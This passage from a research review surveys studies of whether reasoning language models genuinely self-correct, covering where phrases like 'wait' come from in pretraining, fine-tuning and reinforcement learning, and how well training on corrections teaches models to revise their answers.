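Chen, Wu and colleagues also examined the checks that models carry out after giving an answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five wrong answers, all by changing the formatting. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. These results are much worse than the repair rates for Kang and colleagues' models. Part of the difference may be that Kang and colleagues counted tentative answers, such as "So the answer is 5?", which a model might revise a moment later. They also tested different models, including a later version of DeepSeek-R1.

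The researchers then took 62 cases in which DeepSeek-R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer. They cut off each trace after the first wrong answer and told the model, with examples, to work out what had caused the failure, consider alternatives and adjust its strategy. The models reached the right answer in 43 cases (69.3%).

This shows that the models could often solve problems on which their own checks had failed. The experiment didn't compare the richer reflection with a plain retry, so we can't tell whether the reflection was responsible. In Weatherhead and colleagues' experiment, a plain retry did nearly as well as written reflection.

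The instructions also went only to models whose answers were wrong, which an answer key was used to determine. The result therefore measures how often models corrected wrong answers, but not how often the instructions would have led them to change correct ones to wrong ones.

In another experiment, Chen, Wu and colleagues tested whether individual steps were necessary. They took successful traces for ten questions, replaced one step at a time with an incompatible alternative, and let the model continue from there. If the model still reached the right answer, they treated the original step as probably dispensable. Many steps met this criterion, which they take as evidence of redundancy. But the model could also have reached the right answer by correcting the faulty replacement, in which case the result would be a sign of successful self-correction.

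The findings about shallow checking may also be specific to the models of early 2025. In MiniMax-M2, a newer model that wrote about three times as many steps per trace as DeepSeek-R1, self-monitoring was more common in correct traces than in incorrect ones. Most of its reflection was still self-monitoring, with little diagnosis of why an attempt had failed. Such checks may be more useful in a stronger model, but this comparison, too, is a correlation across whole traces, so it can't show that the checks produced the right answers.

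## Where do phrases such as "wait" come from in training?

In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had begun to re-examine its work during training. DeepSeek trained the model with zero-RL, which applies reinforcement learning (RL) directly to a base model (one that has learned only to continue text) without first fine-tuning it on reasoning traces. "Wait" and similar words became several times more frequent as training went on. *Understanding Aha Moments* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) quotes the best-known example, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment". DeepSeek wrote that reflection emerges from the model's interaction with the RL environment, and many readers inferred that RL had taught the model to reconsider.

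That inference assumes that the base model did not already write this way and that the new wording came with better answers. By the spring of 2025, researchers had found reasons to doubt both assumptions.

### What the base model already wrote

Critics soon found reflective wording in the base models that other groups had used to replicate DeepSeek's result, but they had not checked DeepSeek's own base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested it on 500 competition maths problems. Without any RL, it wrote "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". Partway through a question about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and then gave a correct formula for the number of entries in the first *n* rows.

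R1-Zero still reflected more often than its base model, so RL had some effect. To count reflection, Liu and colleagues searched for a short list of phrases and had GPT-4o-mini confirm each case. They left "wait" off the list because it produced too many false positives. Even "check again" did not always indicate reflection. In one reply, it was only an instruction to try the next number in a search. Their results show that reflective wording existed before RL, but not how much more often R1-Zero wrote "wait".

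R1-Zero's replies also grew much longer during training, which many people took as another sign of reflection. On the 500 problems, the average correct reply grew from 621 characters in the base model to 4,965 in R1-Zero, and the average wrong reply grew from 1,039 to 8,206. Liu and colleagues traced part of the growth to GRPO, the group-scoring algorithm that DeepSeek used, which divides each attempt's score by its number of tokens. If two wrong attempts each score −0.58, one with 100 tokens receives −0.0058 per token and one with 1,000 tokens receives −0.00058, so training discourages the long one less. When Liu and colleagues trained a small Qwen model without this division, its wrong replies became much shorter, with no notable loss of accuracy.

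The bias can't fully explain why replies got longer. Among correct replies it favours short ones, yet R1-Zero's correct replies became eight times longer. Replies also lengthened at first under the corrected algorithm, as the reward rose.

However, longer replies do not always contain more reflection. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied zero-RL to ten base models, using about 8,000 maths problems for each. Replies grew longer in nine of them. The researchers then used GPT-4o to label the replies for behaviours such as verification (checking a result) and backtracking (abandoning a method that has failed). In most of the Qwen2.5 models, these behaviours did not become more common as replies grew longer. Mistral-7B's longer replies were partly mixed-language gibberish that ran to the length limit.

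Liu and colleagues also tested whether R1-Zero was more accurate when its replies contained reflection. They took the problems on which at least one of eight replies contained reflection, sampled 100 replies to each, and compared the replies with and without reflection on each problem. Replies with reflection were more accurate on slightly more than half of the problems and no more accurate on the rest, which is evidence against a reliable benefit. As with d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's reasoning shifts, reflection may also be more common in attempts that are already going badly.

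### Reflection during pretraining

If base models can already reflect, they must have learned to do so from text. *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (Essential AI, 2025) looked for this ability in 40 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of OLMo-2, a family of models whose developers release every stage. Each checkpoint received a problem with faulty reasoning already filled in, followed by "Wait,". The faults came from another model or from OLMo-2's own failed attempts.

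A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint about 5% of the way through training continued one faulty solution with "we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8." When the errors came from other models, at least one recovery occurred in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and test. One recovery is a lenient criterion, but accuracy also rose steadily with more pretraining, and its correlation with the logarithm of the computation used averaged 0.76.

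In the tests on the models' own errors, the share of replies that openly acknowledged a mistake rose fairly consistently with pretraining, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.88 on the six tests. The correlations for accuracy were lower on every test, between 0.09 and 0.69. Acknowledging mistakes seems to have emerged earlier in pretraining than correcting them. The problems were hard, though, because Essential AI kept only those that every checkpoint of a given size had failed.

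One comparison varied the added words. On school maths problems, later checkpoints recovered more often even with no "Wait,", so the ability did not depend on the prompt. Adding "Wait, I made a mistake" raised accuracy much further. The plain "Wait," fell in between, and Essential AI found that a weighted average reproduced its accuracy:

$$a_{\text{Wait}} = e\,a_{\text{told}} + (1-e)\,a_{\text{none}}$$

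Here *e* is the share of replies that openly acknowledged an error, $a_{\text{told}}$ is the accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake", and $a_{\text{none}}$ is the checkpoints' accuracy with no added words and no open acknowledgement. More pretraining raised *e*, so the same "Wait," became more useful.

As in Tsui's tests, the experimenters supplied the "Wait,". Kou and colleagues found that the finished OLMo-2 7B base model writes "wait" only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens when it solves problems in its own way, and that the fine-tuned and RL-trained models built from it never wrote it in their samples. A model can evidently learn to use "wait" without often writing it itself.

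### Tracing the word through 120 models

In an October 2026 study, Kou and colleagues compiled a map of 120 released or final models and what is known about their training. They had the models solve problems from MATH-500 and used a program to count how often "wait", in any spelling, appeared per 1,000 tokens of output. For the main comparison, they grouped models by training route and treated a base model as lacking the word if it wrote "wait" less than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens.

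| Training route | Models that write "wait" | Median rate per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL from a base without the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, from a base without the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Further training of a base that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| RL on a model that already writes it | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |
| Base model not released | 4 of 4 | 4.24 |

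The 18 zero-RL runs raised accuracy by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" remained nearly absent in 17 of them. In Kou and colleagues' runs on Qwen2.5-Math models, no other reflective opener replaced "wait", and "however" accounted for nearly all uses of the openers on their list.

The contrast is especially clear among four models built from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a zero-RL model, scored 91.4% and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. DeepSeek's distilled version, fine-tuned on traces from DeepSeek-R1, scored 89.5% and wrote it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens, or more than 7,000 times per 2.4 million. QwQ-32B, whose training began with fine-tuning, also writes the word often, while DAPO, another zero-RL model, hardly ever does.

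The size of the accuracy gains depends partly on how the base model is evaluated. The Qwen2.5-32B base scored 10.8%, 35.8% or 50.4% in Kou and colleagues' evaluations, depending on the set-up, and Open-Reasoner-Zero's gain is measured from the lowest of these scores. Liu and colleagues had already found that an unsuitable prompt format can make a base model score well below its ability. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 69.0% on MATH-500 when given only the question and 0% with the format DeepSeek had used. Some of the 42.9-point gain therefore comes from RL adapting the model to a format. Even so, a different zero-RL recipe raised Qwen2.5-32B from 50.4% to 83.8%, and the model never wrote "wait" in the sample.

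The exception among the 18 is General-Reasoner, trained from Qwen3-4B. Its base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After RL, the rate was 0.29 per 1,000 tokens, mostly in sentences such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." RL can therefore occasionally make the word much more common even when the base model almost never writes it. Kou and colleagues suspect that the habit was latent in the base model, because Qwen3's pretraining included extra reasoning and synthetic data. When they applied their own RL recipe to the same base model, the rate afterwards was 0.03 per 1,000 tokens.

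All 14 fine-tuned models adopted "wait" by the threshold applied to the zero-RL runs, 0.05 uses per 1,000 tokens. The count of 13 out of 14 uses a threshold of 0.5, which excludes Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B. That model writes "wait" 0.2 times per 1,000 tokens and more often opens sentences with "but" and "perhaps".

The zero-RL count depends little on which runs are included. Kou and colleagues excluded released models whose published accuracy they could not come close to reproducing, and those with many unfinished replies. With these models included, the word stayed nearly absent in 22 of 23 runs.

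These comparisons are observational, and the routes differ in more than whether the training data contained "wait". But a causal explanation is plausible, since fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce its examples. Yang and colleagues saw the same pattern in sentence openings. Models fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces favoured "Wait", "Hmm" and "Okay", while the ordinary chat versions of similar models favoured words such as "First" and "According". On one algebra problem, a model of each kind correctly answered 63/400, but only the R1-trained one added "Wait, just to make sure".

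### One model family, stage by stage

Researchers can use OLMo-3, the successor to OLMo-2, to find the training stage at which "wait" first appears within a single model family. Its developers released checkpoints from pretraining, mid-training (a later stage on a more selective mix of text) and two training routes that include RL.

| Stage of OLMo-3 7B | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens | MATH-500 accuracy |
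|---|---|---|
| End of main pretraining | 0.04 | 0.1% |
| After mid-training | 4.03 | 35.7% |
| Finished base model | 4.94 | 51.2% |
| RL directly from the base | 12.68 | 84.9% |
| Fine-tuning and preference training from the base | 3.86 | 90.0% |
| RL after that fine-tuning | 4.52 | 91.0% |

The word "wait" became about a hundred times more common during mid-training, when the developers included thinking traces in the data. The model also learned to solve the problems during this stage, so the timing alone doesn't show whether the increase came from the traces or from greater ability. Several Qwen2.5 models could solve half or more of the problems and still didn't write "wait", which suggests that ability alone doesn't produce the word.

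Annotators judged 15 of 27 sampled occurrences of "wait" after mid-training to be reflective, compared with 2 of 27 from the earlier stage.

RL directly from the base model then made "wait" much more common. Sentences beginning with it shrank from an average of 11.8 words to 6.1, the comma after it often disappeared, and repetitions such as "Wait, wait" became more common. On one problem that the model solved both before and after RL, Kou and colleagues counted 10 occurrences in the base model's reply and 36 in the RL-trained model's, which was only slightly longer. The base model wrote "Wait, is that correct?" The RL-trained model also wrote "Wait, 2 is 2/1", although that value was already right. This one example doesn't establish how common such empty uses are, and Kou and colleagues' planted-error test indicates that the word was still linked to real errors.

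RL does not always produce such an increase. Kou and colleagues ran their own RL recipe for 400 steps from the same OLMo-3 base, without the usual penalty for drifting from the original model, and the rate fell to 0.81 times its starting value, compared with a rise to 1.58 times at the same point in the developers' run. The measured rate also depends on the sampling temperature. At a lower temperature, the developers' final RL model wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and nearly a third of its replies hit the length limit.

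The table's two routes used different temperatures, so their rates are only roughly comparable. Still, the more accurate route has a much lower rate, and RL after fine-tuning hardly changed that rate.

### A "wait" that RL removed

To test the roles of fine-tuning and RL directly, Kou and colleagues took a model that did not use the word "wait", Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and fine-tuned it on 512 correct solutions with sentences that opened with "Wait,". They then trained it with RL for 400 steps. Before the experiment, they predicted that RL would make the word more common.

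As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote "wait", at a rate of 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. Fine-tuning on only 64 examples produced a rate of 1.60. After 400 steps of RL, the final model did not write the word once in about 3 million tokens. Over those steps, accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%, and the average reply shrank from 2,466 tokens to 767.

"Wait" may have become less common simply because the replies became shorter. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's replies hit the 3,072-token limit and therefore earned no reward. If "wait" was more common in those replies, training would have reduced its use along with reply length, whether or not the word itself did any harm. Kou and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens. They also ran a version in which the examples used the neutral opener "Next," instead.

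| Seeded word and token limit | "Wait" rate after fine-tuning | "Wait" rate after RL | Accuracy before RL | Accuracy after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Wait,", 3,072 tokens | 7.52 | 0 | 41.0% | 77.6% |
| "Wait,", 8,192 tokens | 7.45 (finished replies) | below 0.01 (finished replies) | 43.9% | 68.2% |
| "Next,", 8,192 tokens | 0.02 | 0 | 40.2% | 66.6% |

The word disappeared again, and Kou and colleagues conclude that RL penalised the word itself. The control weakens the length explanation but doesn't rule it out, because 23.3% of the replies still hit the longer limit before RL began. A simpler possibility is that RL undid a style that a small amount of fine-tuning had only weakly established. Under the shorter limit, RL also removed 88% of the seeded uses of "Next,", which has no reflective meaning to penalise.

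The model did not need the word "wait" to improve. The versions seeded with "Wait," and "Next," finished within two points of each other under the longer limit. In separate runs with the shorter limit, the same base model reached 74.4% and 74.2% from RL without seeding, not far below the 77.6% it reached after learning to use "wait" and then ceasing to.

A model can also write "wait" more often without becoming more accurate. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning wrote "wait" 1.56 times per 1,000 tokens after fine-tuning, and the version with added RL wrote it 2.58 times, but accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 93.0% to 91.1%. The model had little room to improve on that test, so RL may have helped it elsewhere. Since either measure can rise without the other, a rising count of "wait" is not enough to show that RL has taught a model to reconsider. The word may still be useful to a model that has come to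 rely on it.

### Reflection without the word

A model can also check its work without writing "wait". The strongest evidence comes from two studies of the same model. When Zeng and colleagues trained Mistral-Small-24B with zero-RL, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% of replies to about 50%. In one reply, the trained model substituted a solution back into the original expression, found that it failed, and wrote "let's try another possibility" before reaching the right answer. Kou and colleagues later examined this model and found "wait" only seven times in 1.5 million tokens. The few genuine uses came after the final answer, too late to improve it.

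Zeng and colleagues also saw the two measures diverge within a single training run. As DeepSeek-Math-7B trained, GPT-4o labelled a growing share of its replies as containing checks, while the share containing words such as "wait", "recheck" or "however" stayed low and flat. When they read the replies, they found models recalculating intermediate results without marking it as a check.

These figures depend on GPT-4o's labels, and its instructions to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors" may have encouraged generous labelling. Longer replies also contain more to label. When Kou and colleagues compared two automated judges with human annotators, one judge got even the direction of a trend wrong. The exact rise is therefore uncertain, but the worked examples of silent checking don't depend on the labels. Those examples are also consistent with a weaker version of DeepSeek's original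 claim, in which RL does increase checking but the word "wait" is a poor measure of it.

The findings on where these phrases come from may not apply to the largest models. The RL runs that Kou and colleagues studied used models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, English maths problems and rewards for the final answer. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained from a model with 671 billion parameters. Kou and colleagues also cite a 2026 report of self-verification emerging from zero-RL in a trillion-parameter model, but that report does not give the rate of "wait" in the base model. For R1-Zero, the examples from DeepSeek-V3-Base make it likely that RL amplified an existing tendency. Comparing how often the base and trained models write "wait", with the same prompts and settings, would show how much the rate increased.

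## Can training teach the phrases without the skill?

Fine-tuning on reasoning traces almost always teaches a model to write "wait", as Kou and colleagues found, but the model may not learn to correct its answers. To show that training taught only the phrases, researchers have to find that reflective text became more common while the recovery rate did not rise. If accuracy also rose, they have to trace the gain to something other than revision, such as better first answers. Few experiments measure all of this, so most answer only part of the question.

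### Training on scrambled reasoning

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 correct traces from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview. They then repeated the training with damaged copies of the traces. In one version, they shuffled the steps in each trace but left the written-up solution at the end intact. A step beginning "Alternatively" could therefore come before the idea it was meant to replace. The table gives average accuracy over four sets of competition maths problems.

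| Traces used for training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.7% |
| Intact traces | 66.3% |
| Traces with wrong final answers | 63.1% |
| All reflective keywords removed | 63.0% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps replaced with steps from other traces | 44.5% |

The model trained on shuffled traces used more reflective keywords than the one trained on intact traces, and over 92% of its responses opened with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively". Yet it was no more accurate than the original model. Li and colleagues measured accuracy but not recovery, so shuffling may have made the first answers worse and the model may have repaired some of them. But a "wait" in the opening line can't be a response to an error, so the model had learned the word without learning when to use it.

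Traces without the phrases also kept most of the benefit of intact ones. Removing every reflective keyword lowered scores by 3.3 points, and even that drop may be mostly noise, because removing only 20% of the keywords lowered scores by 4.0.

When Li and colleagues deleted two-thirds of the steps from the training traces, the trained model's accuracy fell to 53.5%, and it used reflective keywords 45 times as often as the original model. That increase is small in absolute terms, because the original model used only about 0.01 keywords per response, or fewer. The trained model therefore probably used less than one per response, compared with about 40 to 260 after training on intact traces.

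In *Style over Substance*, Lippmann and Yang (2025) argue that much of what models gain from training on reasoning traces comes from the style of the traces. They had GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, write solutions that followed a template and included set phrases such as "Wait" and "Let me double-check". They then fine-tuned three models on about 18,000 of these solutions and, separately, on the same number of traces from DeepSeek-R1.

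On MATH-500, Ministral 8B rose from 52.8% to 77.0% after training on the templated solutions and to 78.2% after training on R1's traces. The gap was larger for Qwen2.5-32B, which gained 6.6 points from the templated solutions and 12.2 from R1's traces. Ministral still rose to 62.8% when the templated solutions were altered to end in a wrong answer, compared with 56.2% when it trained on questions and right answers with no working.

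These gains don't show that the phrases helped. Lippmann and Yang acknowledge that even the altered solutions contained correct reasoning up to the answer. The experiment also lacks the most useful comparison, GPT-4o's reasoning on the same problems without the set phrases. Li and colleagues made a similar comparison by removing the keywords, and most of the gain remained. Neither experiment measured how often the models corrected a wrong answer.

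### What distilled models copy

Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Hán Dān Xué Bù (Mimicry) or Qīng Chū Yú Lán (Mastery)?*, tested whether models distilled from a larger one also learn which problems need more work. People take longer over harder problems, and DeepSeek-R1 tends to write more on the problems that take people longer, with an average correlation of 0.64. In six models distilled from R1, the average correlation was 0.34, below the 0.53 of the ordinary chat models they were compared with. The distilled models were still more accurate on average than the chat models, at 90.0% against 85.7%.

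The distilled models wrote more, but they matched length to difficulty less well. This resembles learning to write "wait" without learning when to check, although Hu and colleagues did not measure revision. Part of the drop in how well length matched difficulty may come from counting only the reasoning trace for the distilled models but the whole reply for the chat models.

*Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes an extreme case that it calls "formalistic long-time thinking", in which small distilled models repeat themselves and reflect at such length that they never give a final answer. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that copying can do harm because a model that has learned through RL to reason in its own style may reason poorly when fine-tuned to use another model's style.

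Evidence from two papers suggests that distillation can transfer real searching and checking as well as the words. *Why Distillation can Outperform Zero-RL* (2025) found that a distilled model expressed uncertainty and used connecting words much more than a zero-RL model did, and it links this wording to more flexible reasoning. In *ReJump* (2025), distilled models explored and verified more than the models they were built from, but they also overthought and lost track of earlier work more often. The paper suggests that this can lower accuracy on MATH-500 while raising it on Game of 24, a number puzzle that rewards trying many combinations, so whether the extra searching and checking helps depends on the task.

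### More reflection, better first answers

Kang and colleagues measured the effect of training on a model's first answers separately from its effect on the model's corrections. They took traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-8B that ended in the right answer and stated it more than six times along the way. They made six copies of each trace, cutting the first copy after the first candidate answer, the second after the second, and so on. The model that had written the trace then added a final answer to each copy.

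A trace cut after the sixth answer is much longer than one cut after the first, so Kang and colleagues gave the six training sets 28 million tokens each. The one-answer set covered 6,754 problems and the six-answer set 3,405. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on each set.

Among models trained on Qwen3-8B's traces, those trained on the six-answer set scored an average of 4.05 percentage points higher than those trained on the one-answer set. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain and reflection after the first answer for only 0.3, even though the models trained on six answers wrote an average of 5,636 more tokens of reflection per problem.

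Kang and colleagues suggest that longer traces expose a model to several ways of solving the same problem. That is plausible, but they did not test it. When they compared two models before and after RL, most of the gain again came from better first answers. These improved by 7.7 points in the smaller model and 4.6 in the larger, while the contribution of reflection rose by 0.1 and 0.3 points.

The fine-tuning result is less surprising given how Kang and colleagues chose the traces. Each trace had to repeat the right answer many times, and they state that all the shortened versions also solved their problems, so nearly all the candidate answers at the cuts must have been right. Training therefore gave the models practice in rechecking right answers but few, if any, examples of wrong answers being corrected, which left little opportunity to learn correction.

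Kang and colleagues addressed this objection in a second experiment. They found about 6,000 problems for which they had two traces from Qwen3-8B, one with at least one correction and one in which every candidate answer was right. They built five training sets from these problems, varying how many traces contained a correction. Each correction rate in the table is the chance that a wrong candidate answer is followed by a right one.

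| Training traces with a correction | Llama correction rate | Llama accuracy | Qwen correction rate | Qwen accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% | 26.9% | 4.1% | 44.1% |
| 25% | 5.9% | 26.2% | 4.6% | 44.8% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 27.3% | 4.5% | 43.1% |
| 75% | 5.0% | 25.6% | 4.3% | 44.4% |
| 100% | 5.3% | 26.6% | 3.6% | 44.1% |

There is no trend in either model. Both still got more than half of the problems wrong, so they had plenty of errors to correct. This is good evidence that adding examples of correction to ordinary fine-tuning does not teach a model to correct more.

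The comparison leaves out the models as they were before training, so it doesn't show that fine-tuning taught no correction at all. The two kinds of trace may also have been more alike than their labels suggest, since a long trace needed only one correction to be labeled corrective. The mistakes in the examples came from Qwen3-8B rather than from the trained models.

### Practising on the wrong mistakes

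In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model would learn more from its own mistakes. Before turning to RL, they fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash in two ways, using its own attempts at competition maths problems, each followed by a second attempt on request.

For the first method, STaR, the researchers trained the model only on cases in which it had changed a wrong answer to a right one. They ran three rounds of this. For the second, paired fine-tuning, they built artificial corrections by joining a wrong solution to a right one for the same problem. They also tried a version of each method with added examples in which both attempts were right.

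Kumar and colleagues report changed answers as shares of all problems. The last two columns convert these to recovery and harm rates.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 9.7% | 30.0% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 12.1% | 35.4% |
| STaR, with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| Paired fine-tuning | 52.4% | 54.2% | 11.3% | 6.9% |
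| Paired fine-tuning, with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Training only on corrections barely increased the number of wrong answers the model fixed. On a 500-problem test, it fixed 23 before training and 27 after either STaR or paired fine-tuning, a difference that could easily be chance. After STaR, the model also changed about a third of its right answers to wrong ones.

Paired fine-tuning reduced the harm rate from 30.0% to 6.9% without reducing repairs. A model that had only become less willing to change its answers would also have made fewer repairs. The request told the model that its solution might contain an error, and some of the improvement may have come from the model learning to give that suggestion less weight when its answer was right.

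With the right-to-right examples added, the paired version corrected no wrong answers and made no right answers wrong in 500 problems. This is behaviour collapse, in which a model gives its best first attempt and then changes little or nothing. Kumar and colleagues found the same tendency when they measured edit distance, the amount of text that must change to turn the first attempt into the second. The original model sometimes rewrote large parts of its solution, while the fine-tuned models often repeated theirs unchanged. They did not count reflective phrases, so the experiment shows that training on corrections can fail to teach correction, but it does not show that the models learned the phrases instead.

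One reason training on the model's own mistakes failed is that the mistakes came from the model before training, and fine-tuning changed the mistakes it made. Kumar and colleagues measured the paired version's correction rate on two sets of first attempts as training progressed. The rate rose on attempts written by the original model, and rose slightly even for problems outside the training set, but it fell on attempts the model being trained had just written itself.

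Their programming experiment, with Gemini 1.0 Pro, shows a similar split. Paired fine-tuning raised Gemini's success at repairing faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2, from 47.3% to 59.8%. But when Gemini revised its own programs on the HumanEval test, its recovery rate fell from about 17% to 10%. HumanEval has only 164 problems, and the number of repairs fell from 13 to 7. The PaLM 2 programs were also written for problems from the same collection as the training data, which may have made them easier to repair.

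### "Ah! I made a mistake"

Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tried to imitate a model's mistakes closely enough that practice on the imitations would carry over to the model's real ones. They used three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and two tasks, multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. They fine-tuned the models on correct worked solutions, studied the mistakes that remained, and wrote a program to produce similar ones.

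They then trained a second version of each model on a mixture in which 20% of the solutions contained planted errors. One solution adds 9,872 and 86,380 to get 106,252. The next line is "Ah! I made a mistake", followed by the right sum, 96,252. As in Zhao and colleagues' method, they excluded the wrong step from the training loss.

The artificial errors closely resembled natural ones. Wu and colleagues took 100 natural multiplication errors from each of the first versions and generated 10,000 artificial errors for each. In at least 95% of cases, one of the artificial errors matched the natural one exactly.

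To test correction, they cut solutions off just after the first error and had the second version continue. The best results came from Qwen2.5-Math on multiplication. It flagged 100% of the planted errors, to the nearest percentage point, and corrected 99%. It flagged 78% of natural errors but corrected only 40%, about half of the number it flagged. In other combinations of model and task, the models often failed even to flag natural errors. Qwen flagged 94% of planted errors in Sudoku but 8% of natural ones, and Gemma's rates in multiplication were 83% and 20%.

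These "natural" errors came from the version of the model trained only on correct working. The second version was therefore correcting the mistakes of a very similar model, and might have done better or worse at correcting its own.

After announcing a mistake, models often wrote the same wrong step again, though the paper is inconsistent about how often. It reports that Qwen repeated the original error in 25% of its failed corrections in multiplication, but says elsewhere that a model that recognised an error without correcting it "almost always" repeated it. Different ways of counting don't explain the gap, because even if every repetition followed an announced mistake, repetitions would make up only about 40% of the announced mistakes that Qwen failed to fix.

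Qwen's error correction in multiplication improved substantially, so "fails" is too strong a word. The version trained on correct working could not correct errors, while the new version corrected 40% of them. Accuracy rose by less than 5 percentage points, but it started at 92%, so correcting 40% of the remaining errors would add only about 3 points.

In Sudoku, accuracy seems more likely to have risen for another reason. Qwen's accuracy rose by about 10 points, although it flagged only 8% of natural errors. Even if every puzzle had contained an error and the model had corrected all those it flagged, those corrections would account for at most 8 points. The model may have caught some errors later in the solution, which the test didn't count, or the training may have improved its moves in the first place.

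Practice on identical errors carried over surprisingly poorly, probably because many of the artificial errors, like other planted errors, fell on steps the model would normally get right, while its natural errors fall on steps that are hard for it. Redoing a hard step is likely to give the same wrong result, which would also explain why a model repeats an error just after pointing it out.

### More attempts at the same success rate

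A different experiment measured attempts at correction separately from their success. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) tried to push models off topic by altering their internal activity while they answered simple questions. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining how to calculate a probability when the alteration pushed it towards human body positions. It wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly sensible explanation of probability.

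Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved its answer in this way in 3.8% of responses, and smaller models did so in under 1%. McKenzie and colleagues tried to teach the behaviour to Llama-3.1-8B with training examples written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each example went off topic, then contained an admission such as "Wait, that's not quite right", followed by a proper answer. As in Wu and colleagues' experiment, the training loss excluded the part that had gone wrong. McKenzie and colleagues varied the share of these examples in the training data from 10% to 90%, and the rest were ordinary answers.

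The more of these examples the model saw, the more often it stopped and restarted, but the proportion of restarts that led to a better answer stayed about the same. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that training had taught the model the pattern of self-correction without making its self-correction more effective.

That is true of each attempt, but the model still improved more of its answers overall. Suppose a model restarts in 10 of 1,000 responses and half of the restarts help. If training raises the number of restarts to 100 and half still help, the number of improved answers rises from 5 to 50, and so does the share of badly started responses that recover, by the same factor of ten. The restarts that training added in this experiment therefore did improve answers, although "improve" meant only that the last attempt scored higher than the first.

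The success rate may also have been limited because the alteration to the model's activity continued throughout the response and disrupted the second attempt. In a separate test, Llama-3.3-70B continued from off-topic text without any alteration. About 95% of its restarts improved the answer, compared with about 50% when the alteration continued. Training was unlikely to make up for this disruption, because none of the training examples involved altered activity. The experiment also used the same 38 questions for training and testing, so the increase in restarts might be smaller on new questions.

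Asking for the behaviour had a similar effect. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised restarts from 7.4% to 31.7% of responses, but the share of restarts that helped stayed at about half.

### Wrong answers, useful habits

Copied habits can also help prepare a model for later training. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) used RL to train two small models on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started at a similarly low level, but Qwen2.5-3B reached about 60% accuracy and Llama-3.2-3B only about 30%.

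Before RL, Qwen already checked its results and abandoned failing approaches much more often than Llama did. Gandhi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on examples of these behaviors, written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then repeated the RL. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen, and it did equally well when every fine-tuning example ended in a wrong answer.

Extra length could not explain the improvement. When Gandhi and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the examples with placeholder text of the same length, Llama stayed at around 30% to 35% after RL. During RL, the model that had learned several habits at once checked and backtracked more, but set subgoals and worked backwards from the target less. Fine-tuning supplied the habits, and RL strengthened those that led to right answers.

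This result is compatible with the fine-tuning failures in the other experiments, because Gandhi and colleagues measured what the habits made possible after further training. It also does not show that the phrases alone are enough. An example that multiplies 8 by 35, finds that 280 is too high and tries something else contains a real check, even if it never reaches the target. The placeholder text contained neither checks nor phrases. A more informative control would have kept the phrases and removed the checks. Li and colleagues did something similar by shuffling the steps.

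Qwen also came to check its work silently, as one of Zeng and colleagues' models did. Early in training, it wrote comments such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high". Later, it tried one combination after another until it found the answer, without commenting on the failures.

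## What training does make models better at revising?

In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning failed to teach correction partly because training changed the model, so it no longer made the mistakes it was practising on. RL avoids this problem because the model revises attempts it has just written. But a simple version of RL didn't teach revision either, so Kumar and colleagues designed a two-stage method called SCoRe (Self-Correction via Reinforcement Learning).

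### Why plain two-turn training collapses

In the simple version, Gemini 1.5 Flash answered a maths problem, was asked to correct any error, and answered again. Only a right second answer earned a reward. Behaviour collapse occurred again. Both answers became more accurate during training, but the accuracy gap between them did not grow, and the model soon changed its answer much less often.

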